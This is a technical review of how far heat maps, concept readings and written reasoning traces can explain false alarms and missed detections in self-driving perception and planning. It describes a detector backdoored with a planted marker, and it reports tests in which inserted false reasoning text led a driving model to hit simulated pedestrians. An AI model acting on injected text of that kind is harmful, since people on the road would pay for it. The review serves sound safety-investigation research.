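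|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.627 | 0.759 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 | 0.647 | 0.766 |
| VX-CODE | 0.904 | 0.707 | 0.780 |

All three methods did worse on mistakes, especially on wrong classes. Part of the gap may come from differences in confidence, because the detections in the first column all scored above 0.7, and a less confident detection is easier to lose when most of the image is missing. Neither group of mistakes includes phantom detections on an empty road.

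*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that recognise deepfakes. The paper compared the importance Grad-CAM assigned to each image region with the effect of removing that region. Across fakes from 20 generators, the agreement rose with the model's ability to recognise them (correlation 0.94). Where the model couldn't tell real from fake, the map held no useful information by this test. Deepfake detection is a different task from finding pedestrians, but the result is a good reason to test explanations on a detector's errors as well as its successes.

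### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used explanation scores can't show on their own how a model would respond to a changed input. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

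A simplified case with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the brightness of a reflection is a detector's only input, the baseline is a brightness of 0, and the recorded brightness is 0.8. Two detectors give these pedestrian scores:

| Brightness | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 (recorded) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With only one feature, integrated gradients equals the detector's score for the recorded input minus its score for the baseline. Both detectors therefore get the same explanation score, 0.7, even though dimming the reflection slightly has no effect on detector A and removes the false alarm in detector B.

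Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any two ways a model might behave near the recorded input, there are two models that behave in those different ways but have the same explanation score. Suppose an investigator uses only the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The guaranteed rates of correct answers for sensitive and insensitive models then add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

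This is a worst-case result, so an integrated-gradients map of a real detector may still be right. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, where integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. On images, plain gradients and the other simple methods they tried did no better. But the image experiments tested changes to single pixels, whereas an investigator usually wants to know what happens when a whole object disappears.

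*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features one by one fails even for very simple functions in which a single group of features works together, while scoring whole groups can succeed. This fits the earlier example in which the reflection and the crossing caused a false alarm only together.

The theorems leave simpler approaches open. A plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently tiny change. For larger changes, engineers can make the change, run the model, and repeat. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If the engineer changes one feature by random amounts, the chance of discovering that the model is sensitive to it is at least:

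1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here n is the number of runs, δ is the largest change the engineer tries, ε is the smallest change in the output that counts, and L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises very quickly with more features, and in Bilodeau and colleagues' example ten features need roughly 20,000. At the speed reported for D-RISE with YOLOv3, that would take less than five minutes. The guarantee requires knowing L, which engineers rarely do for a large detector, but an effect they observe in a run is real even if L is unknown.

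The theorems don't cover D-RISE because its scores aren't complete, but that doesn't make it reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established mathematically when masking methods can be trusted, including RISE, the method D-RISE extends.

### When two methods disagree

When explanation methods produce different maps, the map that most of them agree on can still be wrong or incomplete. Yamauchi and colleagues knew what their detector with the planted marker relied on, so its maps can be checked. Its average precision fell from 83 to 35 on images without the marker, so it relied on the marker but also used the objects themselves. For the detected aeroplane, D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the marker, while SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted almost the entire box. An investigator who compared only D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ would have missed that the detector also used the object itself.

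Sometimes maps differ because the methods measure different things, as gradients and masking do. VX-CODE alone can produce two different maps for the same object. When it added patches to a blank image until DETR detected a surfboard, it highlighted the board and the sea around it, but when it removed patches from the full image until the detection failed, it highlighted only the board. Both maps can be faithful, since the sea may help DETR recognise part of a surfboard even though DETR can recognise a whole one without it.

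A faithfulness score doesn't necessarily show whether an explanation is true of the model. In the deletion test, engineers remove the highlighted parts and measure how quickly the detection disappears, so a lower score is better. For aeroplanes with the planted marker, D-RISE scored 0.014 and VX-CODE 0.034, even though D-RISE's explanation had missed the aeroplane. Removing the marker was enough to make the detection disappear, so missing the aeroplane didn't worsen D-RISE's score. VX-CODE did better in the insertion test, which needs both cues, scoring 0.891 to D-RISE's 0.680. However, VX-CODE has a built-in advantage in such tests because it chooses patches by the same score that the tests measure.

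Faithfulness measures for concept explanations can also be unreliable. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested three of them on a perfect explanation and two randomised ones. Only SURF, the paper's own measure, consistently gave the randomised explanations worse scores. An incident report that quotes a faithfulness score should therefore name the measure and include its score for a deliberately wrong explanation.

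If one map indicates that the reflection caused the phantom and another indicates the crossing, the investigator can test both by changing each of them in the recording.

### Counterfactual replay

In a counterfactual replay, an engineer reruns the same model version on the recorded scene with one thing changed. For the wet-road incident, the procedure could be:

1. Run the unedited frames and confirm that the detector produces the logged scores of 0.62, 0.74 and 0.81. If it doesn't, the engineer may have the wrong model version or may have prepared the images differently.
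2. Paint the reflection out of every frame in which it appears, using the texture of the surrounding road.
3. Run the edited frames and compare the results with the log.
4. Paint over an equally large patch of empty road in the original frames, to see whether the editing itself changes the score.
5. Repeat the test for the crossing and the bollard, separately and together.

The results for the frame at 0.2 seconds might be:

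| Edit | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Reflection painted out | 0.12 |
| Patch of empty road painted over | 0.80 |
| Crossing painted out | 0.76 |
| Bollard painted out | 0.79 |
| Crossing and bollard painted out | 0.73 |

Only removing the reflection takes the score below the detector's threshold of 0.5. The control edit barely changes the score, so paint marks probably did not cause the drop. The engineer should still run the whole edited sequence through the tracker and planner, because the car braked after three consecutive detections and might still brake if the phantom returned for three later frames.

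Replay is a stronger test than scrambling the weights because it measures how this model responds to the change the investigator cares about. It also works with a sealed copy of the software, whereas the weight test needs access to the model's internals. Motional's researchers tested a suspected cause on a real vehicle by removing the traffic cone, and the car still stopped.

### Avoiding a failure and reproducing it

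*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation that an investigator can test with a replay. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of objects that reproduces the failure when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of objects whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. A failure can have several explanations of each kind.

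In their example, a simulated car on an obstructed track hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore changes nothing, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, even though those two obstacles alone wouldn't cause it. (Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent it, but that's obvious and not very helpful.)

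The same can happen with a false alarm. Suppose that on another wet street, the detector reports a phantom pedestrian whenever it sees a reflection together with a crossing or a bollard:

| Objects left in the frame | Does the detector report a pedestrian? |
|---|---|
| Reflection, crossing and bollard | Yes |
| Reflection and crossing | Yes |
| Reflection and bollard | Yes |
| Reflection | No |
| Crossing and bollard | No |

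The reflection and the crossing form one sufficient explanation, and the reflection and the bollard form another. Engineers can use both combinations to create new test scenes. The reflection alone is one necessary explanation, and the crossing and the bollard together are another. An engineer who removed one object at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the crossing nor the bollard contributed to the false alarm.

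The engineer can try all eight combinations of three suspects, but 15 suspects have 32,768 combinations. Yaacov and colleagues reduce the work by first removing random groups of obstacles and noting which removals change the outcome. An obstacle whose removal alone changes the outcome gets a "responsibility" of 1, one that must be removed together with one other gets 1/2, and so on. Their program then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes, and checks which removals it can undo while keeping the outcome changed. In two driving simulators with 15 to 19 obstacles, this took between 52 and 2,305 runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles, compared with 159 to 3,169 for trying every combination in order of size.

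Their definition of a changed outcome is broad enough that a removal counts even if the car avoids obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 2 instead. An investigator therefore has to check what replaced the original failure. After the investigator paints out the reflection, for example, the detector might report a pedestrian at the bollard.

### Where a replay can mislead

Editing an image to test an explanation can produce one unlike anything the model saw in training. If an engineer covers a reflection with a black rectangle, the model's score may fall because of the rectangle rather than because the reflection is gone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the patches and what replaces them. The results also depend on whether the engineer measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. For a false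 alarm, the engineer should measure the score for the class the model wrongly detected, and for a missed pedestrian, the "pedestrian" score.

The fill doesn't always matter. Yamauchi and colleagues got nearly identical results for VX-CODE with black patches and blurred ones. Trying two fills is still an easy precaution, and if only one removes the phantom, the engineer shouldn't rely on the result. Image generators can produce more natural edits, but they may also add a new shape that affects the detector, so somebody has to inspect the edited frames.

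Engineers could instead remove the highlighted regions from the training images and retrain the model, so that it is trained on images with gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* mentions a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that used this approach, in which several explanation methods performed close to random. Retraining is useful for comparing methods, but it can't establish what the detector in the car responded to, because it produces a different model.

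Running the same frames twice may also give slightly different results, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order and some driving models draw random numbers to produce a path. Yaacov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nothing except the surroundings varies. An investigator should run the unedited scene perhaps 20 times and see how much the output changes. If the original score ranges from 0.79 to 0.83, a drop to 0.12 is clearly an effect of the edit. If it ranges from 0.48 to 0.54, the detector will report the phantom in only some runs, and a single run of each version can't show whether the edit made a difference.

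Objects in a real scene often can't change independently, although Yaacov and colleagues assume they can. An engineer who removes a shop sign should also remove its reflection, and removing a parked van means inventing what the street behind it looks like. If the engineer removes the van but leaves its shadow, the detector may respond to the shadow.

A recording also stays the same when the planner makes a different decision. In the wet-road incident, the planner requested braking at 0.3 seconds, so the later frames show the street from a car that was slowing down. If the edit prevents the braking, a real car would have continued at 45 km/h and its camera would have recorded different images. An investigator can use the replay to establish that the first braking request disappears, but needs a simulator to study what would have happened next, and the simulator introduces its own differences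 from the real street.

### Checks before a report relies on a heat map

A heat map should pass these checks before investigators cite it as evidence of a cause:

- The unedited frames reproduce the logged output on the same model version.
- A second run of the explanation method, with different random masks if it uses them, gives nearly the same map.
- The map changes clearly when engineers scramble the weights of this detector, and they have tested the class in question.
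- The method finds a planted cue in a detector of the same design.
- A different kind of method highlights the same region, or a replay explains the disagreement.
- Removing the highlighted object stops the false alarm with at least two kinds of fill, and an equally large edit elsewhere doesn't.
- Engineers have tested the other plausible causes, both separately and in combination.

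## What did explanations reveal when they were tested on a real car?

In three situations on closed sites, concept readings from CW-Net led a safety driver to doubt a wrong belief about why a test car had stopped. In the most worrying situation, the car stopped safely for a cyclist whom its planner had ignored. The readings gave the team useful leads, but only the readings from the phantom stop beside a traffic cone came from the part of the software that had stopped the car.

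The driving and classification figures below come from Kenny and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which describes the tests. The *Nature* version reports different user studies. The car ran an early experimental planner that, according to Tomov, had "notable gaps", so the planner's mistakes are weak evidence of how Motional's current software performs.

### How the concepts enter the decision

The planner doesn't receive camera images. Its input is a symbolic description of the scene, which lists the road users that the perception software has found, along with the map and the route. The original planner chose a path in four steps:

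1. One network condensed the scene into a set of numbers.
2. Another network proposed several candidate paths.
3. An encoder combined the scene with each candidate path i into a new set of numbers, zᵢ.
4. A final layer turned zᵢ into a score for how human-like the path was, and the planner selected the path with the highest score.

It had learned to do this from 80 hours of expert driving, using inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a scoring rule from examples of good behaviour.

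CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones. A concept classifier, C, turns zᵢ into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new scoring layer, R′, sees only those probabilities:

score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ))

The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained the two new layers together, C to recognise labelled types of driving scene and R′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, the wrapped planner's results were within 1% of the original's on every measure. But two planners with nearly equal averages can still choose different paths in a particular scene, so an investigator shouldn't use the wrapped planner's readings to explain a stop by a car that was running the original.

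The display in the car showed the readings for the selected path only, which can mislead because the planner chose that path by comparing it with others. Suppose R′ doubles the "approaching stopped vehicle" reading and adds the "close to another vehicle" reading:

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Continue slowly | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
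| Continue at full speed | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The car stops, and the display shows 90% for "close to another vehicle" and 80% for "approaching stopped vehicle". The 90% reading is the same for all three candidate paths, so it had no influence on the choice, but a driver would probably take it as the reason because it is higher. An explanation record should therefore keep the readings for every candidate path, not only the chosen one. They are a few numbers per path, so they take up very little space compared with camera images.

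If the network in step 2 generates only candidate paths that stop, the car will stop regardless of the concept readings. Kenny and colleagues traced another case of phantom braking to this network rather than to a concept.

### The stop before the pickup zone

The test car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the cause. The display showed a high reading for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver steered farther away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on, the reading fell and the car drove off. Across the tests, this reading also rose and fell with the car's speed in a way that predicted when the car would stop and start.

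This is decent evidence for the parked cars, but an incident investigator should want more. Moving the car changed its position relative to everything else on the site, including the zone. It also made the planner start again, and in simulation the original planner had been slightly weak at setting off from a standstill.

The display also couldn't have supported the driver's theory. Kenny and colleagues used two lists of concepts, and the one with "close to another vehicle" had no concept for a pickup zone. A record of concept readings needs to include the full list of concepts so that a reviewer can distinguish a concept with a low reading from one the system could not report.

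A bigger problem with treating this episode as a faithful explanation is that the concept readings didn't determine the car's path. The car was running a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier sits beside the planner's scoring layer instead of in front of it. The readings may still be a good guide to what the planner is responding to, since the readings and the path are calculated from the same internal numbers. But Rountree and colleagues warn about this situation, where a concept accompanies a decision without causing it.

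A counterfactual replay could test the driver's explanation more cleanly than moving the car. The planner's inputs are a list of objects and a map, so an engineer can delete the parked cars from the list, or the zone from the map, and run the planner again. The engineer doesn't have to edit an image by painting out reflections or filling in asphalt, which might affect the result. If the planner sets off when only the parked cars are deleted but not when only the zone is, the parked cars were holding it back and the driver was wrong.

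### The stop beside the cone

The car made a phantom stop beside a traffic cone, and the stop recurred at the same place without the cone. The reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped. This case is stronger evidence because the readings did determine the car's path.

Kenny and colleagues aligned the recordings of the runs with and without the cone by stretching them in time, then measured the distance between the curves, where 0 means identical. The distance was 1.12 for the concept reading and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events, so the car had evidently made the same mistake both times. In the other tests, too, the car tended to slow down when the concept reading rose above 50%.

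Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but didn't directly test whether the concept reading caused the stop. Engineers could test that by holding "approaching stopped vehicle" at zero for every candidate path and having R′ score the paths again. If the planner then selected a path that drove on, the reading would have caused the stop. If it still selected a stop, another concept would have been sufficient to cause it. This test is possible only because the planner uses the readings to make its decision, whereas a heat map offers nothing comparable to switch off.

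Neither test explains why the reading rose. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but they acknowledge that CW-Net can't show why the planner treated them as similar. The stop recurred at the same location, so the trigger may have been something fixed there, such as the road layout. An investigator would begin with the stored list of objects. If it contained a phantom vehicle, the error arose in perception and the planner responded sensibly. If it didn't, engineers could delete objects and map features one at a time and watch how the reading changed.

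### The cyclist

In the third set of tests, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, and the car stopped safely each time. The reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout, although anyone watching would have concluded that the planner had recognised the cyclist. As the driver became aware of the low readings, they started the tests at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have led to a collision. The car's built-in, rule-based safety systems overrode it. MIT News describes the backup as an emergency braking procedure that activated when the car got too close.

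Tomov writes that the car was properly detecting the cyclist, while MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to do so. Both are right, because Tomov is describing the whole car and MIT News is describing its planner.

This case should concern anyone who decides which recordings to review, because it involved neither a collision nor a false alarm. A fleet that stores data only after collisions would have kept no record of it. A hard-braking trigger might have caught the stop, but a reviewer would then have seen that the detector had correctly reported a cyclist and the car had stopped in time, and would have had little reason to look further. The planner would have remained just as dangerous, and only the backup would have protected the next cyclist.

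The concept reading was a useful warning, but it was weaker evidence than it looks. The "close to cyclist" classifier had an F1 score of 0.00 on test data. F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's positive results that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it finds, so a score of zero means the classifier found practically none of the real cases. The reading would therefore have been low near almost any cyclist. It would also have been low if the planner had been avoiding cyclists but representing them with a different concept, and the driver would then have slowed down for no reason. Only the later analysis established that the planner had chosen dangerous paths.

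An ordinary log could have exposed the same fault without any concepts. If a vehicle records the planner's intended path whenever a backup system overrides it, a reviewer can immediately see that the path ran into the cyclist. This method is simple and should also catch other hazards that the planner ignores, including those for which nobody has defined a concept. It would miss cases where the planner ignores a hazard but happens to choose a safe path. In those cases, a mismatch between the detector's output and the concept readings may be the only sign that something is wrong.

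Kenny and colleagues are less clear about the repair. They blame the missing inputs when describing the tests, but in their conclusion they suggest that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training method did not compensate for how rare those scenes were. Fixing the inputs should come first, because more scenes with cyclists won't help a planner that receives no usable information about cyclists.

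### The user studies

Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 participants to check whether other people would change their minds as the driver had. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, the other saw generic ones, and both rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large effect of about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings.

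The driver was wrong in all three situations, so the study couldn't show whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Many participants who read "close to another vehicle" accepted that as the cause instead of the pickup zone. They might have done the same if the zone had been the real cause and the reading had been misleading.

The studies in the *Nature* version come closer to measuring understanding, because they tested how well people could predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants, compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, a tougher comparison than a generic message. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.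 This study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, made while a person was driving the car. The tests in which CW-Net controlled a vehicle took place on closed sites.

All these studies concern people trying to anticipate what a car will do. Nobody in them had to use stored records to find the cause of an incident, and no study has shown that the explanations prevent crashes. Some of the practical drawbacks would matter less in an investigation. The Rundown notes, for example, that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, but an investigator can spend a week on them.

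The three episodes also can't show how often the readings help, because Kenny and colleagues present them as notable situations in which the explanations proved beneficial. An investigator would also need to know how often a reading pointed to the wrong cause or to nothing useful.

### What "faithful" covers

When the main version of CW-Net chooses among its candidate paths, the design guarantees that the concept readings fully determine the choice. This guarantee doesn't cover the perception software, the network that proposes the paths or the backup systems. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but the cyclist tests are a counterexample. In those tests, the planner would have continued, and the backup braked.

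It also doesn't ensure that a concept means what its label says. The preprint's test results give reason for doubt. Averaged over the concepts, accuracy was 54%, precision 23% and recall 77%. For a single concept with exactly these figures, 1,000 scenes would break down roughly like this:

| | Classifier reports the concept | Classifier doesn't report it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept applies | 126 | 38 |
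| Concept doesn't apply | 423 | 413 |

More than three-quarters of the reports would be wrong. The preprint's figures seem to conflict with MIT News's statement that training on 130 million labelled examples enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. According to The Rundown, the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also show classification errors.

A wrong reading can still be what drove the decision, so weak classification doesn't make the readings unfaithful. But a reading may also carry information unrelated to its label, which researchers who study concept-based models call leakage. CW-Net's training encourages leakage because R′ has to imitate the original planner using only the concept readings. The imitation can improve if the classifier encodes anything useful in those readings, such as how fast a path is or how much room it leaves.

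The wrapped planner drove almost exactly as well as the original even though its concepts were often wrong, which suggests some leakage. R′ also has to distinguish between several paths through the same scene, even though mostly the same labels apply to them. Some differences between the paths' readings will be legitimate, since a path that turns off before a stopped car doesn't approach it. The rest would be information that the label doesn't describe.

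Engineers can check a label before they rely on it. They can add a stopped vehicle to the planner's list of objects in many recorded scenes, and delete one from others, to see whether the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" changes to match. They can also replace the readings with the correct labels, as zeros and ones, and measure how much worse the planner drives. Much worse driving would suggest that the exact values carried information the labels don't describe. If the reading beside the cone stayed high after they deleted every vehicle but fell when they straightened the road on the map, they would know that the planner had stopped for a bend.

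## Can a driving model's written reasoning serve as evidence?

A reasoning trace can help investigators choose cases for review and decide what to test, but it can't establish on its own why a car acted. In tests published in 2026, editing the trace sometimes changed a driving model's path considerably and sometimes had no effect on it, depending on the model and the scene. To find out whether the trace mattered in a particular incident, an engineer has to edit it, rerun the model and compare the paths.

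### Why the text is attractive

Vision-language-action models turn camera images into both text and driving actions. Researchers have mostly tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, which write a sentence such as "Slow down because the light ahead is red" before they generate a path of 64 points. In both models, the path can also depend directly on the images and the car's recent motion.

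Other models connect reasoning to the planned path differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent movements. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into a single planning token, which a separate planner uses to generate the path.

A driving model's written reasoning looks like a ready-made explanation record. It takes up almost no storage, and a company can search millions of sentences for the word "pedestrian", which it can't do with heat maps. NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, that people can compare the text with traffic rules and show it to passengers.

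NVIDIA's Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) also claim, in *Lost in Fog*, that written reasoning supports safety audits. They write that a model that states its reasoning can be "interrogated, audited, and trusted" in ways that a black-box planner cannot. This is a developer's claim, and their experiments don't test whether an auditor would reach the right conclusion from the text. Tang and colleagues are more cautious, warning that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

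### Changing the text and keeping the scene

Manalu and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on recordings of real driving. They kept the images and motion history, changed the model's text, and generated the path again. In some runs they rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In others they negated it, inserted a decision from another scene, or deleted the text. Any rewording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase.

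The table shows how far each edit moved the path on average, as a percentage of the shift from blanking the cameras:

| Model | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| AutoVLA | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% |
| ORION | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.4% |

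Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to what the text said. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether there was any text at all.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text has little influence. That is fair for most of the models, but blanking every camera is an extreme comparison that makes other effects look small. In Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which can determine whether a car passes a cyclist or hits one.

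Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber found a much stronger effect in the same model. In *VLADriveBench*, they inserted text into models driving in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, text about a stopped car shortened Alpamayo 1.5's planned distance over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. When they inserted such text at every planning step, the car had travelled 20 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own text didn't change the planned path, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the effect.

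Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. They infer that text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous, but not when it dominates the view.

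Each condition had only four runs. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, so simulated images probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

Researchers took text that ORION, a model trained on CARLA images, had written before braking and inserted it elsewhere. This shortened the model's planned path in 82% of steps. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and replacing the whole text with the repeated word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. The text influenced the path, but not through its meaning, so an investigator could not learn from it why the car slowed.

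*CausalDriveBench* is limited evidence against trusting reasoning traces, because its finding that contradictory texts left the path nearly unchanged comes from a single scene. In that scene, Alpamayo 1.5 also kept the same path whichever of its other inputs the researchers hid, and a model called OpenREAD did so whenever it had images. The paper calls the finding an existence proof, which shows that the text can fail to affect the path but not how often it does.

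These results are compatible if the text's influence varies from scene to scene. A company therefore can't test a model once and assume that its traces explain every later incident.

### Hazards that the model registered but did not brake for

The text could still be useful if it reliably showed what the model had detected and the model acted on what it detected. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Alpamayo 1.5 acts on what it detects, using pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier that read the model's internal image data told the two versions apart with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58% of the paths the model planned in the obstacle scenes hit the obstacle.

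Some of the closest obstacles left too little room to stop, so that percentage overstates the fault. A test in which the model kept replanning as it drove is more convincing. Cercola and colleagues made the vehicle ahead stop in simulated reconstructions of real drives. In 24 scenes, the model's car had to brake to avoid a collision. The car slowed by about 2 m/s compared with a run in which the vehicle ahead kept driving, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes.

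The path generator could make the car brake. When the researchers gave it the obstacle's exact position as a constraint, without retraining it, the car avoided the stopped vehicle in all 24 scenes. The information was already in the model but had too little influence on the path.

The car's own recent motion was the main influence on the planned path. In 120 clips of real driving, removing the motion history changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the reasoning text changed it the least of all the inputs tested. The effect on forward movement matters for false alarms and missed detections because both usually concern braking.

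In a simulated test, Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning traces that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the text. It does show that "stop" in a trace is poor evidence that the model planned to stop any differently.

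The classifier result is also limited, because a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge. All their hazards were simulated too, because recordings of cars heading towards a stationary obstacle in their lane are rare. But Senna, a model that chooses between driving decisions expressed in words, has the same problem as Alpamayo. It chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a stopped vehicle was ahead, even though its text often described the vehicle.

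### Why the text and the path can change together

Priyadershi and Frtunikj report what looks like the opposite result. They degraded the images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways, with noise, fog, darkness or excessive brightness, and compared Alpamayo-R1's output before and after. When its text stayed identical, the path deviated by 4.1 metres on average. When the text changed, the path deviated by 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as much.

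By the paper's formula, each of those distances is a norm over the whole path, so it grows with the number of points. Dividing by the square root of 64, the number of points, gives a typical distance per point of about 0.5 metres for unchanged text and 2.7 metres for changed text, and leaves the ratio at 5.3. These smaller distances fit the paper's other results better, since the average error against the real drives rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres under the heaviest noise.

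The finding is compatible with a text that has no influence on the path, because degraded images can change both. Suppose fog hides the vehicle ahead. The language part of the model no longer mentions it, and the path generator, working from the same poor images, no longer keeps its distance. An invented example shows how researchers could distinguish this from a text that causes the change:

| Images | Text | Source of the text | Planned distance |
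|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Keep distance to the vehicle ahead" | Model | 45 m |
| Foggy | "Keep lane, the road is clear" | Model | 60 m |
| Clear | "Keep lane, the road is clear" | Inserted | 46 m |
| Foggy | "Keep distance to the vehicle ahead" | Inserted | 59 m |

When the model writes its own text, a change in the text is associated with a 15-metre difference in distance. Inserting the other text changes the distance by only one metre, so almost all the difference comes from the images. If the inserted texts had produced 59 metres with clear images and 46 with fog, the text would have been the main cause. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured only cases where the model writes its own text. They say that the relationship is correlational and that the text and the path may depend on the same internal data.

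Random numbers could be another shared cause. The model uses them to choose words and then to generate the noise that it turns into a path. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but if both steps drew on one sequence of random numbers, a sentence of a different length would also have changed the starting noise. The paper doesn't rule this out. An engineer who edits a trace should therefore set the path's starting noise separately, so that it stays the same.

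Priyadershi and Frtunikj also compared the model with and without its text. Limiting the output to one token raised the average error on undegraded images from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. This suggests that writing a sentence improves the path somewhat. But the test removed the text rather than changing its meaning, so it doesn't show that the stated reason is the reason for the manoeuvre.

### What a trace can mean after a false alarm or a missed detection

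After a false alarm, a trace can at least help investigators decide where to look first. If the car in the wet-road incident had used such a model, and the model had written "Stop for the pedestrian at the crossing", they would have started with whatever looked like a pedestrian rather than with the traffic lights or the map. But the sentence wouldn't show whether the model had mistaken the reflection or the bollard for a pedestrian, and the car might have braked for some other reason.

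Nguyen and colleagues found a series of phantom stops by accident. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When they inserted text telling it to accelerate, it completed the route every time. As they conclude, this is further evidence that the text influences the path. But it doesn't prove that the imagined obstacles caused the stops, because a command to accelerate might have overcome a stop whatever its cause. Inserting a neutral sentence that mentioned no obstacle would have been a better test.

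The objects that a trace names tend to depend on the images. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed cited objects from the images in more than 400 cases across three models, and the new traces no longer mentioned them. But in *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 Alpamayo 1.5 traces by hand and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they made claims that the images didn't support. For example, one trace placed a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane.

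After a missed detection, a reasoning trace that mentions the pedestrian does not show that the planner used that information. Engineers who assume it did may look for a fault in the brakes or the controller when the fault lies between the model's image data and its planned path. Engineers who instead decide that the model needs more pictures of pedestrians may be trying to improve pedestrian recognition that already works.

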